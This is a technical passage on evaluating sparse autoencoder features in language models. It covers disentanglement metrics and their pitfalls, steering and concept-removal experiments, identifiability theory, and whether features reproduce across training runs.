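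The comparison also depends on how the researcher encodes the concepts, because treating a category as a single number favours dense features, while splitting it into yes-or-no variables favours sparse ones. If colour is a number from 1 to 4, the dense colour unit matches it perfectly. If each colour is a separate yes-or-no variable, the dense unit's average correlation with the four variables is 0.52, whereas the eight-unit code scores 1.

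### When the metrics mislead

The table's assumption of equal importance doesn't always hold. Three of the four colour units are enough to identify the colour, because the fourth colour is present whenever those three are off. A probe that gave those three units equal weight and ignored the fourth would give a completeness of 0.47 instead of 0.33. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* used boosted decision trees as probes, while Eastwood and Williams used random forests or a sparse linear method. Scores from different papers may therefore differ because of the probe.

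The logarithms also make the scores depend on the number of factors and units, so the same amount of mixing can look less serious with a longer list of factors or a larger dictionary. A unit that matters equally for two factors has a modularity of 0 if the list has two factors, 1/2 if it has four and 2/3 if it has eight. Likewise, a factor shared equally by four units has a completeness of 1/3 in a code with eight units, but 0.86 in a dictionary of 16,384.

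*How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019) objects to the use of entropy itself. A unit that reflects one factor well and all the others equally poorly should score highly, but the paper constructs a case in which such a representation scores only 0.6. Similarly, a unit with 70 per cent of its importance on one factor and 3 per cent on each of ten others has a modularity of 0.46, although it is clear which factor it represents.

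Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, tested the metrics on artificial codes whose exact relation to the factors was known. Correlated factors can raise the MCC of a mixed code. In the rotated example, if colour and shape were correlated at 0.9, the unit for their sum would be correlated at 0.97 with each. A version of MCC that can match this unit to both factors would then score 0.97, even though no unit separates them.

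Large dictionaries can also make these metrics misleading. When Joshi and colleagues increased the number of units from 1.5 to 10 times the number of factors, the modularity of a linearly mixed code rose from about 0.42 to 0.80, probably because the probe had more mixtures available and could find some that happened to lie close to a single factor. Over a similar range, the MCC of a code that spread each factor over several units fell from about 0.85 to 0.65, even though the factors were still fully recoverable. Modularity correctly stayed near 1 for this code.

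An MCC can also be high by chance, because it selects the best match from many units. Joshi and colleagues report a score of 0.83 for pure noise in a setting with twice as many samples as units. They estimate that the score for noise grows roughly as

√(2 ln m / n)

for m units and n samples. This gives about 0.15 for 65,536 units and 1,000 samples, but 0.67 for the same units and 50 samples. Choosing the best unit on one set of samples and computing its correlation on another largely removes the problem. Joshi and colleagues recommend reporting the score of a random code alongside the real one.

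### Four concepts in generated sentences

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, applied both metrics to features of language models. They used a grammar to generate 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences, each labelled with four concepts: voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). Repeating sentences that were both scientific and positive let them set the correlation between these two values in the training data anywhere from 0 to 1. They chose each concept's best feature on the training data and tested it on sentences in which the concepts were uncorrelated, which avoids two of the problems with MCC.

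They studied Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, language models with about 70 million and 2 billion parameters, without changing either model. They trained several kinds of SAE on the generated sentences, including ReLU and TopK versions, and compared them with public SAEs trained on ordinary text. They also trained a sparse shift autoencoder (SSAE), which learns from the difference between the activations for two sentences. For comparison, they fitted a linear probe to each value of each concept.

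The probes had much higher MCCs than any SAE until the correlation in the training data reached 0.9, when the probes' performance dropped sharply. SSAEs and TopK SAEs were generally the best unsupervised methods. SSAEs remained stable even when scientific and positive sentences coincided completely in the training data. The public SAEs did about as well as the best SAEs trained on the generated sentences, so a researcher with a large general dictionary may not need to train another for each set of concepts.

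The DCI scores help explain the low MCCs. For every kind of SAE, modularity, informativeness and explicitness were high, but completeness was relatively low. The concepts were present and easy to recover, and most features were informative about only one of them, but each concept was spread over many features. The models' original neurons did not have the same high scores.

To estimate how many features each concept was spread across, Mueller and colleagues restricted a probe to k features and increased k until its performance levelled off. This generally took about ten features. With ReLU SAEs, performance had not levelled off even at 10 to 50 features, but these SAEs were hardly sparse in this experiment. Roughly half of their features were active at a time, compared with 2.4 per cent in the TopK SAEs for Pythia and 0.6 per cent in those for Gemma.

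Some loss of completeness was inevitable. Even if each of the four domains had its own perfect feature, the concept "domain" would still occupy several features, like colour in the eight-unit code. But this can't explain why the restricted probes needed about ten features, because they predicted single values such as "science". The SAEs may have separate features for words or topics classed as scientific in the grammar, such as "scientist" and "theory". Each could be monosemantic on a finer list of concepts. Mueller and colleagues call the pattern feature splitting, but their scores don't distinguish a useful division of the concept from an arbitrary one.

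The high modularity should also be read with some caution. The dictionaries had many more features than there were concepts, and Joshi and colleagues found that modularity can rise for mixed codes under that condition. Their experiments did not cover discrete concepts like these, so the size of the effect here is unknown. The test also included only four concepts, so a feature that responds to both the past tense and something outside the list, such as recipes, would get a perfect score.

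### Additive effects on many concepts

A feature can predict a concept without controlling it, so Mueller and colleagues tested the features by steering, which means changing a feature's activation while the model runs. For each value of each concept, they took the feature that correlated with it most strongly and set it to five times its maximum activation. They added the autoencoder's reconstruction error back so that any change came from the steering. They then used a probe on the model's last layer to measure how much the log-odds of every concept value changed.

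Let Sᵢⱼ be the size of the change in value j when the feature for value i is steered. Selectivity measures whether a feature affects only its own concept:

selectivity of feature i = Sᵢᵢ / Σⱼ Sᵢⱼ

Independence measures whether a concept responds only to its own feature:

independence of value i = Sᵢᵢ / Σⱼ Sⱼᵢ

Both sums exclude every value of the concept that i belongs to. If steering the science feature lowers the log-odds of "news", for example, that doesn't count against the feature. Because the sums also exclude the intended effect, the scores can exceed 1. A selectivity of 0.5 means the unintended effects add up to twice the intended one.

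| SAE | Correlation in training data | Selectivity, Pythia | Independence, Pythia | Selectivity, Gemma | Independence, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| TopK | 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| TopK | 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| SSAE | 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| SSAE | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.72 |

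These are averages, and some individual features did much better, with selectivity as high as 1.29 and independence as high as 1.67. Stronger correlation in the training data lowered the average selectivity of the TopK SAE for Pythia but raised it for the Gemma TopK SAE, so it did not consistently make steering worse.

The averages look worse partly because each sum covers many values. The four concepts have eleven values, so if all of them are included, a feature can have unintended effects on seven to nine. With eight, a selectivity of 0.84 means that the average unintended effect is about 15 per cent as large as the intended one, and a selectivity of 0.25 means that it is about 50 per cent as large. Even so, a feature that moves eight other values half as far as its target, on average, is a poor means of control.

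The most surprising result is that pairs of features hardly interacted when steered together. Mueller and colleagues call two features disjoint if the effect of steering both equals the sum of the effects of steering each separately. When they used this sum to predict the joint effects, the predictions explained between 98 and 100 per cent of the variance in the measured effects.

Steering effects can be additive even when selectivity is low, because additivity requires only that one feature's effect doesn't depend on whether the other is also steered. Suppose that steering a science feature raises the log-odds of "science" by 4 and of "positive" by 2, while steering a positive-sentiment feature raises them by 1 and 3. If steering both features together raises both log-odds by 5, the effects add perfectly, even though each feature affects both concepts.

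A simple mechanism could produce this pattern. Steering a feature adds a multiple of its direction to the activations. If the rest of the model responds roughly linearly, the effects of any two directions add up. Additivity is close to guaranteed for SSAEs, because Mueller and colleagues trained them on the last layer, where the linear probe also measures the effects. The result is more informative for the other SAEs, which they trained on a middle layer.

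Perhaps the features that best detect a concept in the input are the wrong ones to steer. Arad and colleagues (2025) found almost no overlap between the features that detect a concept and those that control it in the output. Mueller and colleagues therefore repeated the test with features chosen for their estimated effect on the final probe. The effects became much larger, but selectivity and independence were generally slightly lower.

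Some unintended effects may also reflect what the model has learned about language. Scientific writing often uses the passive voice, so pushing the model towards science might make the passive more likely even if the feature represents only science. Low selectivity therefore shows that a feature is an imprecise control, but doesn't prove that it has several meanings. The study also covers only simple generated sentences and four categorical concepts.

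### Removing one class and keeping the others

Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025) report a more favourable result in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*. They compared the neurons of Gemma-2-2B and a DeepSeek-R1 model with SAE features on five labelled data sets, including news articles on four topics and words labelled by part of speech. For each class, they took the 80 units with the highest average activation. On the part-of-speech data, about 38 per cent of the top neurons were common to all four classes, compared with about 18 per cent of the top features in an SAE with 16,000 features.

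Fereidouni and colleagues argue that such overlap is too crude a measure, because a unit may respond to several concepts at clearly different strengths. Their separability score compares the distributions of a unit's activations for the k classes. It starts from the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which is the entropy of the average distribution minus the average entropy of the separate ones. The score for a unit is

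√(JSD / log₂ k)

which is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. The score for a layer is the average over its units.

| Gemma-2-2B | Parts of speech | News topics | Emotions | Encyclopedia categories | Named entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| SAE, 16,000 features | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| SAE, 65,000 features | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

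SAE features separate the classes better on every data set, but the score doesn't measure monosemanticity in the usual sense. A dense unit for colour that takes the values 1 to 4 for the four colours would score 1. A unit that is on for red and off for the other three colours would score only 0.64 by the formula alone. Fereidouni and colleagues add a rule that gives a unit a score of 1 if it is active for only one class. The red unit then scores 1, but so does a feature that is active on a single input. Larger dictionaries tend to contain more rare features, so the rule may account for part of their advantage.

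They also tested whether greater separability makes a concept easier to remove. Their method, Attenuation via Posterior Probabilities (APP), reduces each activation according to how strongly it indicates the target class. If an activation is three times as likely under the target class as under each of three others, the probability of the target is 3/6, and APP halves the activation. It leaves activations far from the target's usual range unchanged.

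The main measure was the loss of accuracy on the target class minus the average loss on the other classes. On news topics, APP scored 0.35 with the original neurons and 0.60 with one of the larger SAEs, and it disrupted the model's general predictions less with the SAE. Across 40 comparisons of accuracy and classifier confidence, Fereidouni and colleagues found that SAEs did better than neurons in 38 with APP but in only 19 when the method set the relevant units to zero, so the SAE's advantage depends on suppressing features selectively.

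Across models and data sets, the separability score correlated with the selectivity of partial suppression at 0.77. This supports the score as a predictor of selectivity, but the calculation pools SAEs with original neurons. SAEs generally did better on both measures, so part of the correlation may reflect that difference rather than a relation that holds among SAEs.

These findings are compatible with those of Mueller and colleagues because the two studies test different kinds of separation. Fereidouni and colleagues removed one news topic and checked the effect on other topics, which are alternative values of the same factor. Mueller and colleagues left out such alternatives and checked the effect on other factors, such as tense. They also pushed a single feature far above its normal range, whereas APP adjusts many features within their normal ranges. A dictionary may therefore work well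 for removing one topic without damaging the others but be unreliable for adding a topic without changing the tone.

### Supervised dictionaries as a yardstick

Low scores are hard to interpret if nobody knows what score is achievable. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) addressed this by building a dictionary from known concepts and comparing SAEs against it. They studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Anna and Tom went out, Tom gave a book to", where the right continuation is "Anna". Earlier research had identified three relevant attributes: the name that occurs once, the name that occurs twice, and which of the two comes first.

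The supervised dictionary has one direction for each value of each attribute. The direction for "Anna" as the name that occurs once is the average activation over all sentences with that value, minus the average over all sentences. The dictionary then approximates an activation as

overall average + u(single name) + u(repeated name) + u(order)

where each u is the direction for the attribute's value in that sentence. To change "Anna" to "Maria", a researcher subtracts one direction and adds another. Makelov and colleagues compared the result with the activation from a sentence that really contains "Maria". An edit succeeds if the model predicts the same next token in both cases.

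SAE features have no labels, and several may jointly represent a name. Makelov and colleagues therefore let each edit remove one active feature and add another, choosing the features that brought the activation closest to the desired one. This tests whether a dictionary is useful for control without requiring its features to match the supervised ones.

A dictionary could pass this test without separating the attributes. With about 100,000 features, an SAE could have one for every combination of two names and an order, like the unit for red triangles in the sixteen-unit code. Replacing that feature would change the name correctly but would also overwrite everything else in the activation. Makelov and colleagues detect this by measuring how much of the reconstruction an edit removes. If three attributes contribute equally, a precise edit to one removes a third of the reconstruction, while replacing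 the combined feature removes all of it.

Ordinary ReLU SAEs did much worse than the supervised dictionary. TopK SAEs were competitive with it when trained on sentences from the task, as was, to a lesser extent, a variant with a separate gate for each feature. SAEs with feature directions frozen at random values did much worse than trained ones. Editing is therefore a more demanding test than scores based on activating inputs, on which random dictionaries sometimes did almost as well as trained ones.

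The TopK SAEs succeeded under favourable conditions. They were trained only on sentences of the relevant kind, so the most important differences between activations were the attributes under test. The best results also came from choosing features with knowledge of the desired activation. When Makelov and colleagues instead chose features by how well they detected the relevant name, the SAEs were less competitive. ReLU SAEs trained on general web text did even worse.

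The benchmark depends on choosing the right attributes. Makelov and colleagues tried other attributes, and none worked better. They acknowledge that identifying attributes takes considerable work and that their tasks follow fixed templates. Nobody has a comparable list of attributes for most of what a language model does.

### Making feature directions nearly orthogonal

If overlap between features causes unintended effects, reducing it should make steering more precise. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, tested this by training an SAE with an added penalty on the squared dot products between feature directions. In their theoretical model, as in the toy models of superposition, a feature's reading is a dot product with its direction, so increasing one feature by δ changes another's reading by δ times the cosine of the angle between their directions.

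An overcomplete dictionary can't remove all of this overlap. A known lower bound implies that for n directions of length 1 in m dimensions, the squared overlaps of one direction with all the others add up to at least n/m − 1 on average. The three directions at 120 degrees in a plane reach this minimum, since 3/2 − 1 = 0.5 and each direction has an overlap of −0.5 with two others. For 65,536 features in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, the minimum is about 27. If this total is spread evenly, each feature has an overlap of only 0.02 with each of the others, which a threshold could often remove.

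Miller and colleagues fine-tuned an SAE of this size with the penalty and placed it in the middle of the model. They then fixed its feature directions and fine-tuned the model around it on mathematical problems. The penalty did not significantly change the model's accuracy. The researchers identified 12 features for male first names and swapped one for another in 30 problems, which gave 3,960 combinations. The new name appeared in 74.9 per cent of the answers with the strongest penalty, compared with 62.2 per cent without the penalty.

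This is good evidence that the intended change became more reliable, but the evidence for fewer unintended changes is weaker. Miller and colleagues measured how much of the original answer's wording survived the swap, on a scale from 0 to 1, and how much the distribution of active features changed.

| Penalty coefficient | Wording preserved | Change in active features |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.763 | 0.222 |
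| 0.000001 | 0.746 | 0.254 |
| 0.00001 | 0.730 | 0.235 |
| 0.0001 | 0.773 | 0.214 |

The strongest penalty improved both measures slightly, but the two weaker ones made both worse. The test was also fairly easy in one respect, because changing a person's name doesn't change the answer to a math problem. Since the model was trained to work with the new directions, the experiment shows how to build a more controllable model rather than which features the original model used.

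Mueller and colleagues doubt that orthogonal features necessarily correspond to independent mechanisms, because their features had almost perfectly additive effects but still affected several concepts. A science direction could be perpendicular to every other feature and still change the voice or tone of a text if later layers also use it for those purposes, so ruling out such effects requires measuring the output.

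### When to use a probe instead

Mueller and colleagues recommend supervised methods for concepts that are known in advance. Each of their linear probes identified its own concept almost perfectly and was no better than chance on the others. The information about each concept was therefore available in a single direction, and the SAEs had lower MCCs because of how their dictionaries divided it up. According to Mueller and colleagues, SAEs are also generally worse than simple supervised methods at detecting or steering known concepts on larger benchmarks.

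The comparison of MCCs exaggerates the difference in information between the SAE features and the activations, though. A probe uses labels to combine all the activations, while the MCC uses only one SAE feature per concept value. When Mueller and colleagues let a probe combine about ten features from the sparser SAEs, it recovered most of the performance of a probe on the full activations. Someone with labels for a concept can therefore still use an SAE by selecting and combining its features, but a probe trained directly on the activations is usually simpler.

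Probes have weaknesses of their own. They require labelled examples, and in Mueller and colleagues' experiments they became unreliable when two concepts almost always occurred together. A probe can also succeed when the model has no feature for the concept, as with red in the sixteen-unit code.

The main argument for SAEs is that they can find concepts nobody thought to label. For example, Bricken and colleagues would have had no reason to train a probe for text encoded in base64. Tests on known concepts can't measure this benefit, because they start with the concepts an SAE is supposed to find. The limitations Makelov and colleagues describe support the same argument, since they could build their supervised dictionary only after someone had worked out the relevant attributes.

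Tests on known concepts are still relevant. If a dictionary scatters tense and sentiment over many features, there is little reason to expect it to scatter unfamiliar concepts less. Known concepts may even be easier to capture, since people tend to label common ones, and Templeton and colleagues found that dictionaries are more likely to have features for concepts that occur often. A researcher can also find an unexpected concept with an SAE, label examples of it and train a probe to detect it. The probe can then find examples that the SAE feature missed.

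## Checking whether another training run finds the same features

Features can have clear meanings and match known concepts, yet a different set of features may describe the same data equally well. Variables are identifiable if every best solution recovers them, up to harmless changes such as reordering and rescaling. Unlabelled data isn't enough to identify dense factors without further assumptions. Sparse features can be identifiable if the activations are a linear function of them, but the guarantees depend on conditions that nobody has verified in a large model. In practice, two training runs of a sparse autoencoder on the same activations find some of the same features, but many others appear in only one run.

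### Rotating two independent factors

Suppose that two factors z₁ and z₂, the positions of a chair and a lamp, vary independently, and that each follows a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Their joint density is

p(z₁, z₂) = (1/2π) exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2)

which depends only on the distance from the origin. Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees:

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

u₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2

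The rotation preserves distances, so u₁ and u₂ have the same joint density as z₁ and z₂ and are also independent. If one decoder turns z into images, another can undo the rotation of u and produce the same images. Only z has one unit for each factor, but both models generate every image with the same probability, so no number of unlabelled images can show which model is right.

Most other distributions lack this symmetry. Two independent uniform variables fill a square, and a rotation by 45 degrees turns it into a diamond. When the rotated variable u₁ is near its maximum, u₂ must be near zero, so the two are no longer independent. If the decoder is linear, independent component analysis (ICA) can use this kind of dependence to find the original axes.

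Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that this remedy fails when the decoder may be nonlinear. We can convert each factor to its percentile and then to the standard Gaussian value with that percentile. The resulting Gaussians are independent and stay independent when rotated, so we can rotate them and then reverse both conversions. For two factors uniform between 0 and 1, the point (0.9, 0.5) becomes (1.28, 0), then (0.91, −0.91) after a 45° clockwise rotation, and finally (0.82, 0.18). The new variables are independent and have the same distributions as the original factors, but each depends on both of them. Other angles give infinitely many further solutions. The theorem covers any two or more independent factors with a probability density.

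Unsupervised methods can still succeed, but only because of assumptions in the architecture, training or data. In a β-VAE, the separate noise on each unit can favour the right axes. To find out how reliable such assumptions are, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models using six methods based on variational autoencoders, including β-VAE and FactorVAE. They used seven data sets with known factors and repeated each setting with 50 random seeds. No method was consistently best. The random seed and the strength of the penalty often mattered more than the choice of method, and a model trained with a poor setting could beat one trained with a good setting because of its seed alone. They also found no reliable way to identify well-disentangled models without labels.

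Extra information, such as pairs of images that differ in only some of the factors, can restore identifiability. If the chair moves by 1 and the lamp stays still, one unit of the correct code changes by 1, whereas both units of the rotated code change by 0.71 in magnitude. Preferring the code in which fewer units change therefore selects the correct axes. In *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020), Locatello and colleagues showed that knowing how many factors changed, without knowing which, can be enough.

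Another source is an auxiliary label, such as the type of room. Suppose the chair's position has a standard deviation of 1 in offices and the lamp's has a standard deviation of 2, and these are reversed in kitchens. The correct units are uncorrelated in both kinds of room. The rotated ones have a correlation of 0.6 in offices and −0.6 in kitchens, which cancel out over all the images. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2019) developed this idea into a general method in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*. The label has to change how the factors are distributed, but it doesn't have to name them.

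### When a sparse code is unique

Sparse features can avoid the problem without such extra information. Suppose that the activations are h = Wx, where the columns of W are the feature directions and at most k entries of x are nonzero. If two such codes x and x′ give the same activations, then

W(x − x′) = 0

and the difference x − x′ has at most 2k nonzero entries. If every set of 2k directions is linearly independent, the only solution is x = x′, so the code is unique. The spark of W is the smallest number of its columns that are linearly dependent, which lets us write the condition as spark(W) > 2k.

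The three directions at 120 degrees in a plane have a spark of 3, so the condition guarantees unique codes when one feature is active, but not when two are. For example, (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, −1) give the same activation. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. If strengths cannot be negative, (1, 1, 0) is the only code for that activation with at most two active features.

Random directions in m dimensions almost certainly meet the condition if m is at least 2k, however many directions there are. With 100 active features, 200 dimensions would be enough, far fewer than the 920 that the compressed-sensing formula gave for a million features. But this uniqueness holds only for exact activations. In such a narrow space, very different codes can give almost the same activation, so a small error could change the answer completely. Compressed sensing therefore uses a stronger condition, the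 restricted isometry property:

(1 − δ)‖x‖² ≤ ‖Wx‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖x‖²

for every x with at most 2k nonzero entries. If δ is well below 1, codes that differ substantially also give substantially different activations.

Sparsity and linearity are both essential here. Without sparsity, an overcomplete dictionary has infinitely many codes for every activation. Sparsity also rules out the rotation from the Gaussian example, which would turn a code with one active feature, (1, 0), into a code with two, (0.71, −0.71).

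Sparsity alone doesn't ensure that two training runs find the same features if the decoder may be nonlinear. Suppose features for French and legal text never occur together, are equally common, and have strengths of 1 or 2 equally often. Another code could swap the two units whenever the strength is 2, so that one unit responds to weak French and strong legal text. This code is just as sparse and has the same distribution, and a nonlinear decoder could rebuild the activations from it. A linear decoder couldn't, because doubling a unit's strength only doubles the decoder's output and can't change it from French to legal text.

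### Learning the dictionary as well

So far we have assumed that the directions are known, but a sparse autoencoder has to learn them. This requires data in which the features occur in varied combinations. If two features always occur together in the same proportion, no method can tell them apart using the activations alone.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, prove a uniqueness result that also covers dictionaries of different sizes. They assume that M true features generate the activations linearly, that at most K are active at once, and that the directions satisfy a version of the condition on sets of 2K. They also assume that every combination of K features occurs, with strengths varied enough that a finite number of smaller subspaces can't contain them all. Any rival dictionary must describe every activation exactly and meet the same kind of condition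 on its directions. The theorem then implies that:

- no rival can manage with fewer than K active features;
- a rival with fewer than M features needs at least 2K active features on some inputs;
- a rival with the same M and K is the same dictionary in a different order.

The theorem doesn't rule out a larger dictionary that uses K or more active features. It also makes a demanding assumption about combinations. That assumption fails for the network that draws animals if the data contain only a few animals with fixed properties, so a dictionary of whole animals could be sparser there. It also fails in absorption, because "short" never occurs without the feature for words starting with S. Peng and colleagues prove a separate, adjusted result for such hierarchies.

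### Recovering latent variables through supervised training

In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) study when supervised training recovers the variables behind the data, which they call latents. Unusually, their results cover both dense and sparse codes. In their setup, an invertible, possibly nonlinear function turns n latents z into an input. A network turns the input into the activations h(z) of m neurons, and a linear readout U followed by a softmax predicts a label. Zhou and Klindt assume that the true label probabilities are softmax(W\*z) for some matrix W\*, and that training reaches the lowest possible cross-entropy. The rank of W\*, written n′, is the number of independent directions in the latent space that affect the label.

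Under these assumptions, the logarithm of the ratio of two labels' probabilities is a linear function of z. In the network, the same logarithm is a linear function of h(z). If the network has enough neurons to match the true probabilities, the two functions must be equal for every pair of labels, so the part of h(z) that the readout uses must be linear in z. The function that produced the inputs can still be nonlinear. The theorem of Locatello and colleagues doesn't apply because the network learns from labels that have a known kind of relation to the latents.

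Zhou and Klindt prove four results:

| Number of neurons | Further assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| At least n′ | None | The part of the activations that affects the prediction is linear in the latents |
| Fewer than n′ | Mild conditions on the distribution of the latents | The best encoder is generally nonlinear |
| Exactly n, with n = n′ | The label determines the distribution of the latents; latents and activations are non-negative; activations have a fixed variance within classes and the lowest possible energy | Each neuron represents one latent |
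| At least n′, possibly fewer than n | The latents determine the label; at most k latents are active; the measurement matrix has a spark above 2k | The activations determine every latent uniquely |

The third result, on disentanglement in the strict sense, assumes that each latent follows an exponential distribution within each class. Zhou and Klindt call these latents sparse, but an exponential variable is almost never exactly zero, so the latents are dense in the sense used here. The proof also requires the latents to have the same total entropy in every class.

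A calculation with two independent latents, each with mean 1 and variance 1 within a class, shows why the non-negativity and energy conditions are both needed. A neuron's energy is its mean squared activation, which equals its variance plus its squared mean.

| Neuron | Variance | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| z₁ | 1 | 2 |
| z₂ | 1 | 2 |
| (z₁ + z₂)/√2 | 1 | 3 |
| (z₂ − z₁)/√2 | 1 | 1 |

The separate neurons and the rotated ones both have a total energy of 4, so low energy alone doesn't favour either pair. But the last neuron is negative half the time, and a non-negative network can't contain it. The remaining neurons can only add latents, and a sum has more energy than a single latent at the same variance. Minimising energy therefore gives each neuron one latent.

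The fourth result is closer to the case that sparse autoencoders address. The labels depend on the latents only through A\*z, where the measurement matrix A\* has fewer rows than columns. Zhou and Klindt show that the network preserves exactly the same information about z as A\* does. If the latents are sparse enough for A\*, they are also sparse enough for the activations, so the uniqueness argument applies.

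Zhou and Klindt use "overcomplete" for a network with more neurons than n′, not for a dictionary with more features than dimensions. Superposition, with more latents than neurons, is therefore undercomplete in their terms when all the latents count towards n. Their fourth result allows superposition because only n′ dimensions affect the label, and the network has at least that many neurons.

### What happened in the experiments

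The simulations support the theory but also show how much depends on training. In the test of too few neurons, n′ was 8 and the number of neurons ranged from 2 to 10. A nonlinear encoder matched the true label probabilities better than a linear one when there were fewer than 8 neurons, and both matched them almost perfectly when there were 8 or more. Zhou and Klindt found the same pattern for all three distributions of latents they tried.

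The test of one latent per neuron used five latents and five neurons. The activations were almost perfectly linear in the latents in every configuration, but alignment with single neurons took much longer. Only 3 of 10 runs without weight decay reached an MCC of 0.90 within a million updates, compared with all 10 runs with weight decay of 0.03.

Non-negative latents mattered far more than non-negative neurons in this setup, although the theorem assumes both. Using a linear output instead of a non-negative one, with the same weight decay, only lowered the MCC from 0.994 to 0.968. Randomly flipping the signs of 10 per cent of the latents lowered it to 0.77, and flipping half of them lowered it to 0.05.

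The sparse recovery test used 16 latents and 8 neurons. A sparse solver that was given the directions recovered the latents almost perfectly when one, two or three were active at a time. An ordinary linear readout explained only about half of their variance, since 8 dimensions can't represent 16 variables linearly. When an algorithm had to learn the directions without supervision, the MCC was about 0.86 with one active latent and notably lower with two or three.

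*Complete or Sparse* says in its abstract that dictionary learning can recover the latents perfectly, which is a stronger claim than these results support. With one active latent, every activation lies on one of 16 rays from the origin, which is about the easiest case. The shortfall probably comes from the algorithm, because the activations contain all the necessary information. The fourth theorem guarantees a unique code once the directions are known, but it doesn't guarantee that an algorithm will find them.

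Language models are also trained to predict labels (the next tokens), but the theorems cover only activations that a linear readout turns directly into label probabilities, not the middle layers, where researchers usually fit sparse autoencoders. As an indirect test on real networks, Zhou and Klindt checked whether neurons with more interpretable responses have closer counterparts in other networks. These neurons had closer counterparts in all twelve comparisons among four vision models, and to a lesser extent in language models. For neurons recorded from two macaques, the correlations were only 0.16 and 0.14, and neither was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

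### Two runs on the same activations

In an early comparison, *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken and colleagues matched the features of two separately trained one-layer transformers by how strongly their activations correlated on the same text. Learned features were more alike across models than neurons were, with a median correlation of 0.72 compared with 0.46. Some of this agreement may come from the text itself, since a feature for a single common token could appear in almost any model.

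Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, applied a stricter test to a single model. They trained two TopK autoencoders with 32,768 features on the same layer of Pythia 160M, using the same data in the same order and changing only the random starting weights. An algorithm then paired the features one to one to maximise the average cosine similarity, once for the encoder weights and once for the decoder directions. Paulo and Belrose counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings and both similarities were at least 0.7.

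Only 42 per cent of the features were shared between training runs. For dictionaries of 131,072 features fitted to Llama 3 8B, the figure was about 30 per cent. Increasing the dictionary size or the number of active features reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the features in one dictionary had no match in any of the other eight.

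Many of these unmatched features were easy to interpret. One, for example, responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1 for predicting when the feature was active. Features that recurred in more runs had higher scores on average, but a high score didn't guarantee that a feature would recur. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

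### Which features come back

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, again changing only the starting weights. For each feature, they counted how many of the other 95 dictionaries contained a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. On average, a feature had a match in about 75 per cent of them. They called a feature stable if it recurred in at least 95 per cent of the other dictionaries and unstable if it recurred in at most 5 per cent. They compared only decoder directions and used a different model and layer, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the 42 per cent that Paulo and Belrose found.

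The type of autoencoder made a large difference:

| Type | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 86% | 76% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 86% | 62% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90% | 50% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90% | 60% | 3.8% |

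Paulo and Belrose had also found ReLU autoencoders more stable than TopK ones. In the table, ReLU autoencoders are more stable but reconstruct worse at a similar number of active features. The autoencoders in the last two rows explain the same share of the variance, and JumpReLU has fewer unstable features, though it uses more features per token.

Unstable features tend to be less important. In the main TopK setting, they were active on 0.18 per cent of tokens on average, compared with 0.44 per cent for stable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing unstable features harmed reconstruction and next-token prediction much less than removing stable ones, even when they removed four times as many unstable features. Descriptions of unstable features were more often about word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. GPT-5 could distinguish stable from unstable features with 88 per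 cent accuracy using only their descriptions.

With more training, the share of unstable features fell, then levelled off at about 8 per cent after 10 billion tokens. Researchers can also combine features from several runs into one dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from different runs, removed near-duplicates, kept the most reproducible ones and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It explained almost as much variance as an ordinary dictionary and contained far fewer unstable features.

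### The same directions with different codes

Two dictionaries can contain the same directions and still give different codes for an input. With the three directions in a plane, one encoder could output (1, 1, 0) and another (2, 2, 1) for the same activation. Nelson and colleagues therefore require both the directions and the codes to agree, up to reordering and changes of sign. Researchers can test this criterion on any model because it doesn't require agreement with the model's true features, which nobody knows.

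Nelson and colleagues prove that two runs nearly meet this criterion if four conditions hold:

- both reconstruct almost every activation with little error;
- the features occur in varied combinations;
- their strengths also vary enough;
- the dictionary satisfies the restricted isometry property for the union of the active features on any two inputs.

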